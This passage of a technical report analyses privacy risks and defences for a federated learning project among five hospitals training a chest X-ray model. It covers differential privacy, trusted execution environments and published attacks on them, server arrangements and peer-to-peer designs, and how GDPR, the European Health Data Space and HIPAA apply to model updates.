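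Simple measures such as pruning can add to formal ones if the hospital applies them in the right order. Pruning an update after adding differentially private noise preserves the privacy guarantee. If the hospital prunes first and adds noise only to the remaining entries, the guarantee fails because the pattern of zeros depends on the patients' data.

SVDefense, Luo and colleagues' own method, doesn't work with secure aggregation because each client sends a simplified version of each layer's gradient, and the server rebuilds these separately for every client. Each client also sends a number that tracks how evenly its cases are spread across the classes, which reveals something about a hospital's patient mix.

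### Testing a claimed defence

Hospital E could test a supplier's claim in four steps.

1. Name the adversary. E should write down what the server receives, whether it can alter the model, and whether the danger is reconstruction, membership inference or a leaked diagnosis. A defence that passes against one of these may do nothing about another.
2. Adapt the attack. E should assume that the server knows the method and its settings, though not the random numbers drawn. A useful check is to give the attack the true image. If the attack scores that image as a poor match, it has not accounted for the defence, and its failure means little.
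3. Test the most exposed records. Aerni and colleagues do this with canaries, which are records designed to be as vulnerable as the worst real ones. They used 500 mislabelled photographs and 64 trained models. If E made ten canaries and included each in a random half of 64 training runs, it would have 320 non-member tests, enough to estimate a 1% false-positive rate roughly. Mislabelled images are a poor choice if the defence ignores labels, so E should adapt the canaries too.
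4. Compare with differential privacy at equal accuracy. E should tune DP-SGD until it matches the defence's accuracy, even if epsilon becomes meaningless, and run the same attacks on both.

Published comparisons often fail the fourth step. On Ren and Zhang's chest X-rays, DP-SGD reached about 85% accuracy and NODE about 89%. Quadrupling DP-SGD's noise lowered its accuracy by only another 0.2 points, which suggests that most of its loss didn't come from the noise and that better tuning might fix it. Differential privacy can be hard to beat even with a loose guarantee. In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025), with epsilon set to 8, four membership attacks did little better than guessing, though that result is an average over all records. If DP-SGD leaks less than the supplier's defence at the same accuracy, E should use DP-SGD.

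## Choosing who runs the server and on what hardware

The defences so far change what a hospital sends. A federation can also choose which organisation runs the server that receives it, and on what machine. In the five-hospital example, one of the hospitals or an outside company could run the server. The hospitals could also put it in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which hides the machine's memory from its operator, or train without a central server.

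### A member hospital or an outside company

A hospital that runs the server can read the other four hospitals' updates, but nobody outside it receives its own separate updates. Hospital E is therefore a better host than its size suggests, because its patients are the most exposed. With secure aggregation, E could still subtract its own update from the sum to learn the total for the other four hospitals, in which A supplies 62.9% of the images.

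However, E may not have the staff to secure a server, and an intruder could read the updates from A, B, C and D. E could rent a machine from a cloud provider and administer it remotely, but the provider could then read the machine's memory.

An outside company has no patients in the data and no update of its own to subtract from a sum. But without secure aggregation it receives all five hospitals' updates, and its cloud provider and support contractors may have access to them too. It may also have customers, such as insurers, who would like to know about the hospitals' patients. The contract should name every organisation whose staff can log in to the server, restart it or copy its disk.

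### How a hospital checks a server it cannot see

According to *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning* (2025), a TEE keeps a program's working data secret, prevents outsiders from interfering with the program, and can prove to a remote party which program it started. Intel's older technology, SGX, protects a single application, has heavy overhead, and doesn't support graphics processors. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that can run ordinary server software.

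The processor encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. The key stays inside the processor, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. This doesn't tell hospital E what the server's program does with its update, which is why E also needs remote attestation:

1. The hospitals agree on the server software and calculate its measurement, a hash of the components that start the machine.
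2. The operator starts the protected virtual machine, and the processor's security firmware measures what it loads.
3. E sends the server a fresh random number, so that the server can't replay an old answer.
4. The server creates an encryption key pair and asks the processor for a report. The report contains the measurement, the firmware version, and a hash of E's random number and the server's public key.
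5. The processor signs the report with its attestation key, which the manufacturer has certified.
6. E checks the signature, the firmware version and the random number, and compares the measurement with the agreed one.
7. If everything matches, E encrypts its update so that only the holder of the server's private key can read it.

The last step matters because many data centres decrypt incoming traffic on a separate machine before passing it on. If that happened here, someone could read E's update before it reached the protected memory.

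### What a valid report leaves open

A report can't verify software that the measurement leaves out. By default, the AMD set-up described in NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* measures only the virtual machine's firmware. An additional setting extends the measurement to the operating system's kernel, the first files it loads and its start-up options. Without that setting, an operator could replace the kernel and still present the expected measurement.

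The federated learning software is stored on an encrypted disk that the measurement does not cover. In NVIDIA's design, a separate key service releases the disk key only after the start-up components pass attestation. Anyone who already has the key could alter the software without changing the measurement, unless the start-up options include a fingerprint of the disk. NVIDIA therefore assumes that the person who builds the machine image, the computer they build it on and the key service are trustworthy.

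The hospitals can reduce this trust. The same inputs always produce the same measurement, so A and B could each rebuild the image from its source code and compare measurements, provided the build adds no timestamps or random identifiers. The server's operator shouldn't also run the key service, because the operator could then approve an altered image.

In NVIDIA's architecture, the host can, by design, read the application logs and change the site's configuration files. If the server's program prints parts of an update to its log, the host can read them despite memory encryption. The host should not be able to lower the minimum batch size or switch off secure aggregation by editing the configuration.

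A TEE also has advantages over secure aggregation. The program inside it can compare individual updates and reject a faulty one without showing any of them to a person. It can also add differentially private noise once, after averaging, which would give no protection from an ordinary server because that server would already have seen the updates. But anyone who gets past the TEE's protections can read the exact updates.

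### What health platforms offered in 2026

NVIDIA's FLARE, the software behind FLIP and the Utrecht–Heidelberg federation, added protected aggregation in version 2.7.0, which is newer than the version Utrecht and Heidelberg used. NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI* still labels the feature a technical preview, and hospitals have to ask the FLARE team for the scripts that build the protected machine. Protected aggregation runs on a hospital's own AMD servers or in Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to its roadmap, NVIDIA aims to add Intel TDX support in the last quarter of 2026.

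According to NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing*, the server and each client exchange attestation tokens when the client registers, and repeat the checks at regular intervals. If a protected site fails a check, the whole system shuts down. In this mode, FLARE also blocks jobs that bring their own code, which would limit attacks like the one on MONAI's client. However, FLARE skips sites without protected hardware. The hospitals should test whether their software refuses to send anything when the server itself presents no token.

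OpenFL, an open-source alternative, takes a similar approach with SGX. Intel's *Deploy Federated Learning More Securely with OpenFL* describes protected areas for the aggregator and the hospitals, and a separate service that attests each of them. Google Cloud describes a commercial platform from Duality Technologies that combines FLARE with Google's protected environment. It lists healthcare as one of the platform's markets.

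Evidence from hospitals is more limited. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry group, reports that the University of Pennsylvania and other teaching hospitals used TEEs to protect aggregation and model updates. It credits confidential computing with a 33% improvement in brain tumour detection. Encrypting memory doesn't make a model more accurate, so the improvement presumably came from training on more hospitals' data.

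### Three attacks through the memory slot

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on TEEs that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What the attacker obtains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under $50 | Contents of SGX memory; false attestation on AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | About $1,000 | SGX attestation keys |
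| TEE.fail | DDR5 | About $1,000 | Keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP |

WireTap and TEE.fail only observe encrypted data, without changing it. They work because the encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If a program stores either 0 or 1 at some address, and these always appear as 7C and E2, an attacker who has learned this pairing can read every later value there without the key. An update's 11 million weights have far too many possible values to match in this way, but signing software handles its secret number in small pieces. With enough of those pieces, the attacker can calculate the signing key. The Hacker News (2025) quotes WireTap's researchers as saying that the stolen keys let an attacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

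Battering RAM uses an interposer to change where data goes. The interposer behaves normally while the machine starts and checks its memory, but later grounds two address lines so that two addresses lead to the same memory cell (Keysight, 2025). The attacker can then copy encrypted data from one region to another or restore an old version. The processor doesn't detect either change because the encryption includes no check for them. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, reports that they extracted sensitive information from highly protected cloud servers.

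TEE.fail extended the listening attack to newer machines. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors among those affected. According to SecurityWeek, the stolen attestation keys can also defeat the protection on NVIDIA's graphics processors. The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system's kernel, as Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, but the attack takes only about three minutes.

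Intel and AMD both responded that their products aren't designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, adds that Intel can't fix the memory encryption with a processor update and that AMD plans no firmware changes. FLARE's planned support for Intel TDX therefore won't avoid the problem.

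Other attacks need no physical access. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack on SEV-SNP, and a flaw Google found in February 2025 in how AMD processors verify updates to their internal code. Manufacturers can often fix software flaws, so hospitals should reject reports that show outdated firmware.

### What the attacks mean for a cloud server

TEE.fail requires someone to insert a circuit board into the server, which can't be done over the internet. In a cloud data centre, the provider's staff, repair contractors and anyone who handled the server before installation could do it. The attack also requires control of the host's operating system, which the provider has. A TEE in the cloud still protects the updates from a curious administrator, a remote intruder with ordinary access and most accidental disclosure, but not from a provider determined to read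 them.

The protection from a trusted execution environment (TEE) is weaker still if hospital A keeps the server in its own building, because A's IT department could open the machine without anyone else knowing. A TEE therefore protects the other hospitals better when the organisation that administers the federation has no physical access to the hardware.

Better physical security at the data centre can't remove the risk from stolen attestation keys. TEE.fail describes a forged TDX report that passed verification at Intel's highest trust level despite containing nonsensical measurements. A dishonest operator could buy a suitable server, extract its key away from the data centre, and use it to sign a report with the measurement that E expects. If the operator then directed E's connection to an unprotected machine, E's checks would still pass.

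The hospitals can make this harder by accepting attestation reports only from processors that the cloud provider has listed in advance. They should also keep secure aggregation on inside the TEE, so that an attacker who breaks the hardware gets masked updates and their sum.

### Rotating the server among hospitals

Swarm Learning removes the permanent server. *Swarm Learning for decentralized and confidential clinical machine learning* (Warnat-Herresthal, Schultze and colleagues, 2021) describes a network in which members train locally and exchange parameters at set intervals. The network admits new members and elects a leader through a private blockchain, a shared record that only authorised members can write to. The leader merges the parameters, and the next round of training starts from the result.

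They tested it by training models to recognise leukaemia, tuberculosis and COVID-19 from more than 16,400 blood transcriptomes (records of gene activity) drawn from 127 studies. They also used about 95,000 chest X-rays, shrunk to 128 × 128 pixels. The shared models outperformed those trained at single sites, and in the leukaemia tests they matched or nearly matched models trained on pooled data. When the researchers divided the tuberculosis data among six sites instead of three, each site's own model got worse but the shared one did not.

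The Swarm Learning experiments used between three and 32 software containers to simulate hospitals, and all the training ran on two servers from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which employed several of the researchers. The experiments measured accuracy and did not include reconstruction or membership attacks. The paper's claim that Swarm Learning "completely fulfils local confidentiality regulations by design" therefore rests on keeping raw records local, which ordinary federated learning also does.

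Later descriptions of Swarm Learning disagree about whether it has a central server. *Privacy-preserving decentralized learning methods for biomedical applications* calls it a fully connected network without one. *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* says it still uses a central server, which members elect and replace during training. The second description is more useful for privacy because whoever merges unprotected parameters can read them.

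Suppose the five hospitals take equal turns running the server over 100 rounds. Each of the other four receives E's update in 20 rounds, and in the remaining 20 E runs the server and its update stays in-house. No other hospital receives all of E's updates, but an intruder could now get some of them from any of the four. If each hospital had an independent 2% chance of a break-in during the project, the chance of a break-in at one or more of the four would be 7.8%.

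The merging rule can expose E further. Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues mostly used a simple average, which counts every site equally. In the example from the first section, one weight changed by +0.200 at E and by much less elsewhere. A simple average moves the shared weight by 0.050, and E alone accounts for 0.040 of that, compared with about 0.001 under federated averaging. Anyone who receives the shared model would therefore learn much more about E under the simple average. (The paper's formula for its weighted average divides by the number of sites once too often, which would shrink every weight to a fifth with five hospitals. This is probably a misprint, since the models worked.)

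*SwarmMAP*, a more recent project, trained models to recognise cell types using data from three institutions. It instead weighted each site by the size of its dataset.

### The dispute over peer-to-peer training

In other designs, hospitals send their models directly to each other and each calculates its own average. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, argue that this gives every participant the same opportunities for attack as a central server. If all five hospitals are connected to each other, they start each round from the same average. When E sends its new weights, each of the others can subtract that average to get E's update, then apply gradient inversion to it.

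Connecting each hospital to fewer others doesn't remove the privacy risk, because each model then mostly reflects the hospital's own patients and those of its direct neighbours. This makes membership inference easier for whoever receives the model. More connections spread the patients' influence more evenly but let each participant see more models. In tests on small photographs, a peer could infer membership more accurately than an ordinary participant in server-based training.

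A dishonest peer can also take over another hospital's model. Suppose A wants E to start the next round with one weight at 0.100. The hospitals use a simple average, and B, C, D and E have values of 0.510, 0.480, 0.540 and 0.700, which add up to 2.230. If A waits for the others' values and then sends E −1.730, the five values add up to 0.500 and E's average is 0.100. A can do this for every weight and so give E a model designed to leak images. Comparing model hashes would reveal the change in a fully connected network, but not in a sparser one, where honest hospitals have different models anyway.

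Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*, reply that peers usually leak less than a server does. They measure how much information one observer gains about another participant's gradient, averaged over participants, and derive this order:

server, no secure aggregation ≥ peers, no secure aggregation > peers with it ≥ server with it

Their gradient inversion tests with ten clients gave the same order. They also object that Pasquini and colleagues assumed an honest server and relied on one unreliable membership attack. The first objection is only partly fair, because Pasquini and colleagues also compared peers to curious and malicious servers.

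Much of the disagreement comes from whether researchers count what one observer sees or what all observers see in total. If the five hospitals form a ring, each receives models from two of the other four, so one curious hospital sees half of what it would in a fully connected network. But the hospitals in the ring receive ten readable models in total per exchange, while a server receives five. Ji and colleagues' measure captures the reduction for one hospital but not the larger total. It also covers only one exchange, although peers need several to agree on an average, and each exchange gives an observer another equation.

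In *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue for a different kind of peer-to-peer training. Participants solve one joint optimisation problem instead of averaging their models, and an observer learns only sums of gradients and how gradients change between steps. For neural networks, this leaked less than server-based training without secure aggregation, but for logistic regression the leakage was similar. The result doesn't apply to Swarm Learning, which averages parameters.

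Results from both sides favour a server with secure aggregation. Ji and colleagues rank it as leaking the least, and Pasquini and colleagues conclude that peers can match it only if they are fully connected and also use secure aggregation. Even then, two colluding peers might obtain one sum with E and one without, then subtract to isolate E's contribution. A federation that chooses a peer-to-peer design should do so for reasons other than privacy, such as surviving a server failure.

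### Logs, deletion and access

Whoever runs the server, no single person should be able to approve software, administer the machine and also erase its logs. In the process NVIDIA describes, the project administrator's system prepares the start-up packages for every site. If those packages include private keys, the administrator could impersonate any hospital. According to NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.8.0*, that release added distributed provisioning. The hospitals should ask whether this lets each of them create its own key.

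An access log should record who opened, copied or exported each update. FLARE's audit log records an event number, a user, an action and a job, and FLARE's roadmap mentions file-level detail as a possible improvement. The hospitals therefore also need logs from the operating system and the storage service, with copies sent immediately to a machine that the server's administrators can't change.

The server can add each update to the total in memory, without writing it to disk, and doesn't need the update afterwards. An archive of 100 rounds, with five 44-megabyte updates per round, would take up 22 gigabytes and fit on a USB stick. Deletion has to cover backups, snapshots of the virtual machine and any transfer service, such as the cloud storage between Heidelberg and Utrecht. Each hospital can keep a copy of its own updates in case investigators need them later. Hospitals normally have to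 trust that the server deletes updates, but attestation can show that it started with software that doesn't save them.

Encrypted transport stops anyone on the network from reading updates, but it doesn't protect them from the server's operator, because the server decrypts what it receives. Both sides should present certificates so that an outsider can't pose as E or the server.

The hospitals also have to decide who gets the final model. Anyone with a copy can attempt membership inference as often as they like. If outside users can only send X-rays to a hosted version, the hospitals can limit queries and return a finding instead of exact probabilities. These restrictions make the attack harder but don't rule it out. Models from earlier rounds make membership inference easier, so outsiders shouldn't receive them.

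### A server for the five hospitals

| Arrangement | Who can read E's separate update | What remains readable with secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| A runs the server | A | The sum for B, C, D and E |
| E runs the server | Nobody outside E | The sum for A, B, C and D |
| An outside company runs it | The company and its cloud provider | The sum for all five |
| TEE in a cloud | Nobody, unless the TEE fails | The sum for all five, if the TEE fails |
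| Rotating leader | Each other hospital when it leads | The sum for the leader's four partners |
| Fully connected peers | All four other hospitals, every round | The sum for each hospital's four partners |

If nobody colludes and the software follows the protocol, as the table assumes, the best choice for the five hospitals is an outside company that administers a TEE in a commercial cloud, with secure aggregation switched on. A and B should each rebuild the software and check its measurement, and C should run the key service, so that the company can't approve its own changes. Secure aggregation limits the cloud provider to the sum of the hospitals' updates, even if it breaks into the TEE's memory.

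Secure aggregation prevents the program in the TEE from checking individual updates, but a leaked update could harm E's patients more than a faulty one could harm the federation.

If the hospitals don't want to depend on a technical preview, E or an outside company can run an ordinary server with secure aggregation. Even with a TEE, the hospitals should not send readable updates, since equipment costing about $1,000 may be enough to expose those updates.

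## Assessing the federation under data protection law

Data protection law covers the server's operator only if the operator receives personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as information about an identified or identifiable person, and sets stricter rules for health data. A patient's X-ray is clearly personal data. An update is a list of numbers that contains no names, so whether it counts as personal data depends on whether someone could use it to learn about a particular patient.

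If updates are personal data, each hospital needs a legal basis for sending them. An operator that only follows the hospitals' instructions is a processor, and needs a contract that covers security, subcontractors and deletion. If the operator also uses the updates for its own purposes, such as improving a product, it becomes a controller and needs its own legal basis. If the updates are not personal data in the operator's hands, the GDPR imposes none of these duties on the operator.

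### The Swedish heart failure project

In 2022, two Swedish healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, wanted to train a shared model that predicts whether a heart failure patient will return to hospital within 30 days. They brought the plan to IMY, Sweden's data protection authority, which had just started a "sandbox" to advise innovators on the law. IMY published its reasoning in *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023).

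The providers planned to train models on values such as sex, age and length of stay, and to send the model weights to a central server after an agreed number of passes through the data. They used no real patient data during the pilot. IMY answered three questions.

1. Could each provider train on its own patients' records? Probably yes. Swedish law lets providers use records to improve the quality of care, and IMY read that provision as covering new technology.
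2. Would the providers disclose personal data to each other? IMY could not rule it out, because the local weights might "remember" patients. It concluded that extracting their data would be "possible, albeit cumbersome", and that the providers could therefore be considered to disclose it.
3. Did the law allow that disclosure? IMY left this open. Patient data is generally secret in Sweden, even between public authorities, and IMY did not examine whether any exception applied.

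The second answer caused the difficulty because IMY treated a possible leak as a disclosure. The providers therefore needed a legal basis for it, although they had chosen federated learning to avoid disclosing anything.

IMY based its second answer on two attacks that one provider might make on the other, using the finished model and its own training data. The providers estimated that an attack would take specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks' work. Nobody ran either attack, so the report gives no success rate.

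One attack was membership inference with a shadow model. The other, which the report calls model inversion, starts with an invented patient and changes the patient's values until the model predicts readmission with a probability near 1. A model can give a high probability to any sufficiently frail patient, including one who doesn't exist, so this result doesn't support the report's conclusion that the patient was probably in the training data. The attack also can't find patients in the training data who were not readmitted.

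In another respect, the analysis understated the risk, because with only two participants, each provider can work out the other's weights in every round and attack those instead of the finished model. IMY also did not decide who was legally responsible for the central server.

IMY limited its conclusion to this project. It listed possible improvements, including simpler models, less overfitting and differential privacy, but did not test any of them.

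### What happened afterwards

Valadi and colleagues report that the project was not extended, and they attribute this to IMY's conclusion. One of them works at AI Sweden, the national AI centre that supported the pilot. They describe the risk IMY identified as gradient inversion, but IMY's report names the two attacks above. Their finding that reconstruction often fails on modern image classifiers therefore doesn't show that IMY was wrong about a model trained on tables.

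They also write that the Swedish regulatory position has since become more favourable, citing a government inquiry, Utredningen om integritetsfrämjande teknik i förvaltningen (2026), *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning*. The inquiry treats privacy-enhancing technologies, including federated learning, as safeguards that public bodies should use where appropriate, and describes this as consistent with IMY's assessments. It suggests that adding other protections to the heart failure pilot might have changed the outcome. IMY has also turned its sandbox into a regular programme and used it to study trusted execution environments in connected vehicles.

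This is a change in emphasis more than in law. The Swedish inquiry repeats IMY's 2023 finding without disputing it, and warns that it is hard to rule out that a model retains its training data. It also stresses that using a protective technology gives nobody a right to share data, so a hospital still needs a legal basis however good its encryption is. The inquiry surveyed 38 public bodies in autumn 2025, and of the 23 that replied, only two used federated learning.

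Norway's data protection authority reached a milder conclusion in a 2022 sandbox, which the inquiry also describes. Banks wanted to train a shared model to detect money laundering, one bank at a time, with a check for leaks after each turn. The authority considered the risk of recreating personal data low, but hard to assess because the technology was new. Both regulators were uncertain, and neither could rely on measurements of attacks on real updates.

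### When a model is anonymous under EU law

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, set out a test for AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could obtain personal data about the people in the training data, either by extracting it directly from the model or by querying the model. The assessment must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

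The controller bears the burden of proof and should keep evidence of how it designed the model and tested it against attacks such as membership inference and reconstruction. The opinion gives no numerical threshold for "insignificant". The Swedish inquiry points out that no general guidelines exist for testing resistance to re-identification, and that this uncertainty can lead organisations to alter their data more than necessary or not share it at all.

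One established method is the motivated intruder test, in which a reasonably competent person without specialist skills tries to identify people using public sources. The protection passes if that person fails. This test is too lenient for a federation's server, because the server's operator may employ specialists and has every update that arrives in readable form. The adapted attacks described in earlier sections are a better test.

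The means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone also change over time. Under recital 26 of the GDPR, assessors should consider cost, time and available technology. The Swedish providers' estimate of a couple of weeks of specialist work dates from 2022, and AI agents have since made such work much cheaper, as Eniolade's audits showed. An assessment that relies on attacks being laborious may therefore be out of date within a year.

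In *Federated Learning* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, and Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) warn against assuming that updates or trained models are anonymous. The controller should decide whether they are case by case, when it designs the system, by asking whether anyone could extract information about a person in the training data from what the participants exchange.

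EDPS and AEPD also note that reconstruction is complicated and works only for a fraction of the training data. This affects the size of the risk, but it doesn't settle the legal status of an update. If an attacker can recover one patient's record from an update, the update contains personal data about that patient, even if the other 199 patients' records are safe. The paper also says that federated learning avoids direct processing of personal data by the central system. A hospital should not rely on that statement alone, because the paper's case-by-case test may lead to the opposite conclusion.

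### Data that the recipient cannot link to a person

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each author's name, and only the SRB could link the codes to people.

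In *EDPS v SRB*, the court held that pseudonymised data is not automatically personal for everyone who receives it. It may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. However, the SRB's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected their comments. It therefore had to tell them that Deloitte would receive the comments, even if Deloitte could not identify who wrote them.

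The case was about coded comments, so applying it to model updates requires some extrapolation. It suggests that whether hospital E's update is personal data depends partly on who runs the server. An outside company with no patient records may reconstruct an X-ray but have no way to identify the patient. If hospital A ran the server, it may have treated the same patient and could search its archive for a match. The same update could then be personal data for A but not for the company.

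Membership inference weakens this argument because the attacker already knows whose record they are testing. A company that can obtain such records, for example an insurer's subsidiary, would find it hard to argue that E's updates are anonymous when it holds them.

The ruling doesn't release E from its own duties. E knows who its patients are and computes the update from their records, so it should tell them that the server's operator will receive the update. The EDPS and AEPD also recommend informing people of the risk that someone could reconstruct their data from the updates.

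In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a similar recipient-based test to the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal has no legal effect until the European Parliament and the Council adopt it and it starts to apply. The hospitals should base their assessment on the definition in force on the day they sign it, and record which version they used. The change would matter most to the outside company, because E can identify its patients under either definition.

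### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space (EHDS) regulation entered into force in March 2025, and most of its rules on reusing health data for research and innovation apply from March 2029. An organisation that wants such data will apply to a national health data access body for a permit, then analyse the data in a secure processing environment, from which it may take only non-personal data. Patients can opt out of having their data reused.

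The five hospitals train on records they already hold, so they may not need a permit for the federation as designed. If they later add data from a permit holder, each update that leaves the secure environment may be personal data, and the access body will have to approve its release. Such approval is practical for a finished model but much harder for hundreds of updates. The hospitals would need the access body to agree in advance on a type of update that may leave, probably one with noise already added.

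A secure processing environment is a legal category, whereas a trusted execution environment (TEE) is a kind of hardware. The Swedish inquiry warns against confusing them, although a secure processing environment can be built using a TEE. A cloud provider's TEE therefore does not by itself satisfy the EHDS.

When a patient opts out, a hospital can leave them out of future rounds by removing their record, but earlier versions of the model were already trained on it. The inquiry proposes that two Swedish agencies study whether privacy-enhancing technologies can support opt-outs under the EHDS.

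*A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis* (2025), by Swedish researchers, proposes testing such questions in a regulatory sandbox. It builds on Health Data Bank, a platform designed to comply with the EHDS. In the paper's supporting results, combining differential privacy with secure aggregation significantly improved the balance between privacy and usefulness, which agrees with the case for splitting the noise among the five hospitals.

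### The United States and HIPAA

The main US federal law on medical records is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its privacy rule covers most hospitals and insurers, and protects health information that identifies a person or could reasonably be used to do so. The rule does not protect de-identified information, which a hospital can produce in two ways.

Under the first, called Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, full dates and record numbers. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use what remains to identify a patient. Although an update contains no names or dates in readable form, E can no longer rely on Safe Harbor if its own audit recovers an X-ray with the patient's name printed in the corner, because E then has actual knowledge.

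The second way, expert determination, suits updates better. A qualified expert must conclude that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying a patient is very small, even when the recipient combines the updates with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the analysis, and needs evidence such as the results of reconstruction and membership tests. Like "insignificant" in the European opinion, "very small" has no fixed numerical value.

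The two routes can differ from a patient's view of privacy. A chest X-ray without a name may contain none of the 18 identifiers that Safe Harbor requires the hospital to remove, so even an attack that reconstructs the image perfectly might reveal none of them. A membership attack that links a named person to a tuberculosis clinic reveals a diagnosis, even though it recovers no image.

If updates are protected health information, a server operator that receives them on the hospitals' behalf is a business associate. It needs a written agreement with each hospital and another with its cloud provider. According to guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services, a cloud company that stores encrypted patient information is a business associate even if it doesn't have the key. By the same reasoning, masking updates would not necessarily exempt the server operator, although the guidance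 doesn't address masking.

A researcher is not a business associate merely because it receives data for a study, so hospitals that share the updates for research would instead need the patients' authorisation, a waiver from a review board, or a data use agreement for a "limited data set", which leaves out direct identifiers. A data use agreement forbids the recipient from identifying anyone, so it is a sensible minimum even for hospitals that believe their updates are de-identified.

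The HIPAA Privacy Rule doesn't mention gradients or model weights. The Department of Health and Human Services' main guidance on de-identification dates from 2012, before researchers used the term "federated learning". Hospitals therefore have no official statement on whether model updates are protected or exempt. Signing a business associate agreement is a small burden compared with discovering after a breach that the federation needed one.

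### From test results to an impact assessment

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when processing is likely to create a high risk, such as when it uses health data on a large scale. The assessment has four required parts, and the hospitals' tests provide evidence for each.

| Part of the assessment | Evidence from the hospitals |
|---|---|
| Description of the processing | A captured update, a list of everything else the server receives, and the organisations that can read it |
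| Necessity and proportionality | Accuracy of the shared model compared with each hospital's own model, including for the worst-served patients |
| Risks to patients | Results for reconstruction, membership inference and leaked diagnoses, with and without the defences |
| Measures to reduce the risks | The settings that passed, and the software checks that enforce them |

EDPS and AEPD accept that federated learning can help a hospital show that its processing is proportionate, because the raw records stay at the hospital. That argument works only if the shared model is useful. If E's own model works equally well for its patients, E has little reason to accept any risk from the federation.

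A test result must be converted into an estimate of the risk to a patient. Suppose E is a tuberculosis clinic, and its audit uses 100 patients from the training data (members) and 100 who were left out (non-members). Without defences, the attack identifies 40 members and wrongly flags one non-member. With defences, it identifies two members and still wrongly flags one non-member. Suppose a real attacker has a shortlist on which one person in 20 is E's patient.

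| Situation | Members found at 1% false positives | Chance that a flagged person is E's patient |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 5% |
| Attack without defences | 40% | 68% |
| Attack with defences, as measured | 2% | 10% |
| Attack with defences, upper 95% confidence limit | 7% | 27% |
| Any attack, if epsilon is 1 for each patient | 2.7% | 13% |

The measured 10% comes from one attack on a small sample. Two successes out of 100 are consistent with a true rate of about 7%, so an assessment without a formal guarantee should use at least the 27% that this rate implies. The false-positive rate is just as uncertain and could raise the figure further. With differential privacy at an epsilon of 1, and ignoring delta, no present or future attack on the protected results can raise the figure above 13%, provided the software adds the noise correctly. The guarantee therefore removes most of the uncertainty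 that a small hospital can't resolve by testing.

An increase from 5% to 13% is hard to call insignificant when the fact at risk is a tuberculosis diagnosis, so E should treat the updates and the final model as personal data even with these defences. The hospitals then no longer have to prove that the model is anonymous, only that they have a legal basis and have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

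If a high risk remains after all the measures, the GDPR requires the hospitals to consult their data protection authority before they start. In the Swedish pilot, IMY had to rely on a description of what an attacker might do, so it may help to bring measured attack results to the consultation.

### A decision record for the five hospitals

The record below assumes that all five hospitals are in the EU, that E is a tuberculosis clinic, and that the tests have not been run yet.

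| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Legal status | Treat updates, their sum and every version of the model as personal data. The hospitals are joint controllers, and the server company is their processor. |
| Adversaries considered | A curious or malicious operator, an intruder, a cloud provider that breaks the TEE, a server helped by one hospital, and anyone who can query the final model |
| Adversaries not covered | Two or more hospitals that collude with the server |
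| Tests required | Reconstruction, leaked diagnoses and membership inference at each hospital, using attacks adapted to the defences; a planted altered model that every hospital's software must reject; accuracy for each hospital and patient group |
| Result that stops the project | Any patient identified from a reconstruction, a membership rate clearly above 2.7% at 1% false positives, or a shared model that is no better for E than its own |
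| Defences chosen | A public model pretrained on X-rays, with only its last layer trained; one clipped, noisy and masked sum from each hospital per round; a total epsilon of 1 for each patient, with enough noise to allow for one colluding hospital; all five hospitals in every round; signed settings and model hashes; an outside company running a TEE |
| Remaining risk | Up to 13% in the shortlist example, or more for someone treated at two of the hospitals; errors in the noise or masking software; a later break of recorded masks |
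| Who accepts it | The chief executive of each hospital, after written advice from its data protection officer. Any hospital can refuse. |
| Next assessment | After 12 months, or earlier if a trigger occurs |

A membership rate above 2.7% would stop the project because it should be mathematically impossible. If a large enough test found such a rate, the most likely cause would be a mistake in the code that clips the gradients, adds the noise or counts the privacy loss.

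If E sends one clipped sum per round, it loses the protection of its 35 local steps and depends more on the masks. If each image has a 0.0016 chance of selection, E contributes no images in most rounds and usually only one in the others. Someone who later broke the masks could study that patient's update, protected only by E's share of the noise. The hospitals should therefore exchange the keys for their masks in person and require the operator to delete masked updates after each round.

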